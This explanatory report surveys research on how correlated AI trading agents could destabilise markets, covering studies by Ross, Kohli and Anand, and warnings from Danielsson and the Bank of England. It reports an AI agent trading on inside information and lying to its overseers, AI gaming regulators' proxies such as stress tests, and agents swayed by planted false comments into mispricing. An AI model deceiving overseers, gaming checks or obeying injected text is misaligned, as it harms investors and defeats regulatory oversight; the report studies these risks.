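To estimate the floor, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They then removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained. The remaining variance was 0.021 for a single model, and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation between models of about 0.48. Averaging 100 such models would leave a variance of about 0.0101, whereas averaging 100 independent models would leave 0.0002.

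More capable models were more strongly correlated, and sharing a provider made no significant difference, much as Goel and colleagues found for wrong answers outside markets. But the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so one unusual model would affect six pairs. Models may also behave alike for good reason, such as when both are cautious because prices are volatile.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. AI agents, which saw a noisy estimate of this value, traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The larger the share of AI agents, the more closely the price followed the true value. The agents' similarity did no harm here because they were all roughly right about the value.

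In another version, every agent received eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower figure. When the true value rose to 120, an agent that believed the comments would estimate it at 92 to 96 and sell at 100 instead of buying. In a market made up entirely of AI agents, the average price error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100 percent when the comments were neutral.

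The same agents can therefore make a market more accurate or much less accurate, depending on what they have all read. These results are weaker evidence about the effect of similarity itself, because each simulated market contained only one AI model. Ross and colleagues measured the correlation between models in one experiment and the damage to prices in another. A mixed group of models might have followed the false comments too.

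### Millions of clients, two opinions

AI agents could soon manage investments for millions of people. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates such agents in a market based on the actual returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022. The simulated agents follow rules and are not language models, but some of their settings, including the correlation of 0.48, come from research on language models.

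However many clients these agents serve, the number of independent opinions among them approaches

1 / [(1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H)]

Here h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's own circumstances. Of the rest, c is the share common to all AI providers. H is the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares, a measure of concentration. One provider had 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66. With c at 0.48 and h at 0.4, the agents' views amount to about 2.0 independent opinions. If countless small providers shared the market equally, the number would rise only to 3.5.

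The value of h matters a lot, but Kohli assumed it rather than measuring it. If 80 percent of the variation came from clients' own circumstances, there would be about six independent opinions.

### Crowded stocks and market-wide falls

In Kohli's simulation, the agents had only two opinions among them, which distorted the prices of individual companies but barely moved the market as a whole. An agent that favors one company usually buys its shares with money from selling another's, so if all the agents favor the same company, its price rises too far and other prices fall too far.

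For the whole market to fall, many agents have to sell shares and hold cash, and two safety rules can make them do this. Half of the simulated clients have a volatility target, which requires their agents to hold fewer shares when prices swing more widely. If the target is 10 percent and measured volatility rises from 10 to 20 percent, the agent sells half of the client's shares. Thirty percent of clients have a loss limit, which requires the agent to sell half of the client's shares after a 15 percent loss. Each rule protects the client who uses it, but when many agents apply the rules to the same prices on the same day, their sales push prices down further, which can trigger more sales.

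Kohli measured the harm by the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. When the agents managed 1 percent of the market, their own trades pushed the index down by at least 0.62 percent in those periods. When they managed 15 percent, their trades pushed it down by at least 2.16 percent.

More varied opinions did not make these falls smaller, and sometimes made them larger. For agents acting on strong opinions, the figure was 1.44 percent when they all used one provider and 2.05 percent when their views were fully independent. This surprising result comes from an assumption, common in finance, that prices move with the square root of the amount traded.

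Suppose a market has two stocks, and the price of each moves by the square root of the net amount that agents have bought or sold. If the agents' opinions cancel out and they then sell 5 units of each stock, both prices fall by about 2.2. If a shared opinion has first led them to buy 20 units of one stock and sell 20 of the other, selling 5 units of each lowers the two prices by only about 0.6 and 0.5, because a sale moves the price less when the net amount already bought or sold is large. When Kohli assumed instead that prices move in proportion to the amount traded, concentration had no clear effect.

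Similar opinions did more damage when they were about the whole market. Kohli simulated five days of false pessimism, which a corrupted data feed might cause. When it affected every provider's agents, the market fell by about 1.2 percent, however concentrated the providers were. When it affected only one provider's agents, the market fell by 1.05 percent if that provider served 80 percent of clients and 0.19 percent if it served 10 percent. Spreading clients across several providers therefore limits the damage from a flaw in one of them, but not from a trigger that affects them all.

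#### A risk that volatility hides

The agents hardly changed the market's ordinary volatility, which over ten simulated years was 19.5 percent without them and 19.7 percent when they managed 15 percent of the market. Volatility reflects every trading day, so a few bad weeks in ten years have little effect on it. A regulator who used volatility as a proxy for stability would have seen almost no change.

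Kohli also compared the agents with a slower automated adviser that had the same opinions and safety rules but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on a staggered schedule. The fast agents caused falls 1.47 to 1.90 times as large. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing speed, but the fast agents also checked every client on the same day, and their clients asked for advice more often after large price movements.

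Kohli replayed actual returns from past crises, adding fast agents that managed 10 percent of the market, and found that their effect varied. In 2020, when prices fell very quickly, the agents deepened the overall drop by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower crisis of 2008, they made it 1.5 points shallower because they sold early and started buying again before the market hit bottom. The 2008 result gives some support to the hopeful view, since the agents brought part of the fall forward without making the final loss worse.

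### Staggering the sales

Kohli then tested ways to make the falls smaller, with the agents managing 5 percent of the market.

| Change | Effect on the worst five-day falls |
|---|---|
| Ten providers of equal size | No measurable change |
| Advice tailored more closely to each client | 3 to 6 percent larger |
| Strong random variation in each agent's opinions | 12 percent larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24 percent smaller |
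| Agents' trading capped once it exceeds a fifth of normal volume | 35 percent smaller |
| Different safety settings for different clients | 52 percent smaller |
| The last three changes together | 63 percent smaller |

Adding providers changes which company's model assesses the market, but every client's safety rule still responds to the same falling market. The last three changes work because they spread out the sales, giving buyers time to arrive between groups of sales. On average, they had no measurable cost for clients. When Kohli combined them, the cap was needed on 0.7 percent of days, compared with about 15 percent when it was the only change.

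The best remedy depended on the safety rule. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the settings reduced the falls by 65 percent, and spreading out the trades reduced them by 19 percent. Volatility mostly comes from events outside the agents' control, so trading more slowly does not remove the shared signal to sell. When every agent used a loss limit, spreading out the trades reduced the falls by 34 percent. Varying the settings had no clear effect, because clients with different mixes of shares and cash already reach their loss limits on different days.

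In real markets, measuring what agents do may also be more useful than knowing which company built them. Kohli generated 240 simulated economies with widely varying conditions and tried to predict the worst falls in the second half of each from data on the first half. In economies held back for testing, an index based on the agents' combined trades, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56 percent of the variation in those falls, while provider concentration explained none. But the formula for the index came from the same theory as the simulation, so real markets would be a harder test.

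The simulation also leaves out investors who might buy when the agents sell too cheaply, or who might anticipate the agents' sales and sell first. The 63 percent figure ranged from 59 to 70 percent when Kohli changed other assumptions, but those tests did not add such investors.

### Identical agents that disagree

The agents in Kohli's market respond alike partly because he gave them the same kinds of rules. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested how much an AI system's decision-making method affects whether it acts like others. They report the results in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of their longer paper *Ex Machina*.

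In one simulated fund, 30 of the 50 investors can either withdraw $1 now or stay. The fund has to sell $1.25 of assets to pay out each dollar, so every withdrawal leaves less for those who stay. When the economy's strength is 0.6 on a scale that ends at 1, staying pays $1.20 if nobody withdraws but only about $0.79 if the other 29 all do, so an investor's best choice depends on what the others will do. When the strength is above about 0.77, staying is better whatever the others do.

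One group of investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each investor kept an estimate of each action's payoff and usually took the action with the higher estimate. After every round, it moved the estimate for the action it had taken a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff.

These investors made good decisions in a strong economy as long as the fund's payments were certain. Anand and colleagues then had the fund pay either in full or nothing, keeping the average payment the same. Over time, nearly all the investors learned to withdraw, even in economies where staying was clearly better.

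Suppose the strength of the economy is 0.8, so the fund fails in one round out of five. If everyone stays, staying is worth $1.60 on average. But five failures in a row would cut an investor's estimate from $1.60 to about $0.94, less than the certain $1 from withdrawing. The chance that any five consecutive rounds all fail is about 1 in 3,000, so this is almost certain to happen during 500,000 rounds of training. After that, the investor stays only when it picks an action at random, which happens less and less often, so it may never learn that staying pays better. Once the other investors withdraw too, staying is worth only about $1.05 on average, and a single failure is enough to make an investor withdraw.

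Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat who sits on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. The investors learned in the same way from similar experiences, without communicating or copying one another. Their mistake then stopped them from collecting the evidence that would have corrected it.

The other group consisted of 30 copies of R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They calculated average payoffs correctly, so occasional failures did not make them withdraw. They all stayed when the economy was strong and all withdrew when it was weak. In between, some predicted that the others would stay because that was best for everyone, while others withdrew in case the rest did. They disagreed even though they had identical instructions and Anand and colleagues had set the randomness of their answers to the minimum.

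Giving each copy a slightly different, imprecise estimate of the economy's strength made their reasoning more alike. All of them adopted the same kind of rule, withdrawing if their estimate fell below a certain level. At a strength of 0.55, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed, depending on which side of that level their estimates fell.

AI agents therefore don't always behave alike, even when they are copies of one model. Ross and colleagues may have missed some of this variety because they averaged five answers from each model before comparing models. An agent that trades on a single answer would probably be less predictable. But Anand and colleagues tested only one language model, in a game where two opposite outcomes can both be reasonable. Copies might agree more often when one answer is clearly better.

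Language models also don't trade like people. According to *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), they relied more on an asset's underlying value and did not produce the large bubbles that human traders do. This could make some markets more stable, but it also makes simulations with language models a poor guide to how people would respond to a crisis.

### Faster and more severe crises

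In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) draws on 2025 work with Andreas Uthemann to argue that AI will make financial crises faster and more severe. The argument starts with the choice a bank faces after a shock. The bank does best to hold its assets or even buy more if the shock is mild, but it needs to sell before everyone else does if the shock threatens to bankrupt it. When the investment firm Archegos failed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse and Nomura were slower and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion.

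Suppose selling costs a bank $1 million and holding on through a crisis costs it $20 million. Selling is then the better choice whenever the chance of a crisis exceeds 5 percent. If the central bank could act fast enough to halve that $20 million loss, the threshold would rise to 10 percent. But central banks respond at human speed, so a bank's AI system may predict that help will come too late and sell at the 5 percent threshold. The speed of AI systems can therefore make a crisis more likely as well as shorter.

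AI trading systems can act together without communicating. When one sells, the price falls, and others treat the fall as information. If many banks use the same few models, those models are more likely to interpret a fall in the same way. Danielsson expects crises that once took days or weeks to take minutes or hours.

He also expects AI to calm markets when the systems choose to hold on to their assets. Mild shocks might then cause less trouble than they do now, and severe ones more. People would have fewer small crises to learn from, as the opposing view predicts, but the large crises would be very fast.

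The damage before a crisis could still build up slowly. Regulators judge a bank's safety by proxies, such as how much it borrows and how it performs in a simulated crisis. Danielsson argues that AI could find "leverage that does not show up as leverage", or adjust a bank's investments to pass the simulation without changing its risk. AI may also write the reports that regulators read. Because banks use similar systems, their hidden risks would be correlated and might go unnoticed until a crisis. The collapse could then be fast but not early, as in October 1987 and August 2007.

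The simulations support only parts of this argument. Kohli's agents did the most damage in the rapid fall of 2020, but did not deepen the slower crisis of 2008. R1 never withdrew from a strong fund, which counts against the idea that AI investors will panic easily. None of the three studies included a central bank that could intervene, so they didn't test how the speed of its response affects investors' decisions.

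### The Bank of England's warnings

Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in her June speech *Agents of change* that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond in the same way to the same triggers. She thought this was more likely if their objectives drift from their original goals or from the public interest. But she said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

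Breeden suggested that regulators consider building public goals into the agents' objectives, or creating a switch that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a crash. Kohli's results suggest that such a switch would work better alongside measures that spread out the selling, because it would then have to act less often.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, raised similar concerns in his 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*. The news site FIN summarized the speech as a warning that AI traders could make markets brittle and highly correlated, and that their incentives could conflict with those of regulators and the public. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons). By November 2026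 he was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

These are warnings about what may happen, and the Bank of England is still collecting evidence. It told Parliament in April that it would test for herding that could worsen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulated market in which language models manage investments, to find out what makes the models act alike and which changes could prevent it (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026).

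### What simulated trading can show about gaming

None of the three market studies trained agents to raise a flawed measure. Ross and colleagues gave their agents false information, and Kohli's agents followed fixed rules. The Q-learning investors learned from a score, but the score was the money they were supposed to earn, and they ended up with less of it. The studies can therefore show how similar systems fail together, but little about how long gaming stays hidden before the failure.

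Kohli's agents with volatility targets come closest to proxy gaming. They use recent volatility as a proxy for risk, much as the mutual fund company's software used trading volume as a proxy for liquidity in 2010. When these agents sell, they raise the volatility that other agents respond to. But none of them looks for investments that are riskier than their recent volatility suggests.

Suppose an investment strategy has a 95 percent chance each month of gaining 1 percent and a 5 percent chance of losing 30 percent. It loses about 0.55 percent a month on average, but an agent using it has a 54 percent chance of having no losing months in its first year. If a fund has 100 of these agents and their losses are independent, at least one will almost certainly lose money in the first month. If they all lose money at the same time, there is a 54 percent chance that the fund's managers will see no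 losses all year. A simulation could let agents discover this strategy at different speeds, then measure how soon anyone noticed the problem and how much the fund had lost by then.

Danielsson describes a 2024 study in which a single AI agent, told to obey securities law and maximize profits, traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. The next step would be to put many such agents in one market with auditors and rival firms that have a reason to expose them.

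Even then, gaming might look easier to correct in a financial market than it is elsewhere, because prices can return to a true value that the researchers know. Ross and colleagues suggest applying their ideas to medical billing, where hospitals could use AI to describe treatments in ways that raise payments, and insurers could use it to reject claims. Nobody knows exactly what the correct total would be. If many hospitals' systems learned the same way of making illnesses sound more serious, costs would rise everywhere and, as with the fifty lenders, no single hospital would stand out.
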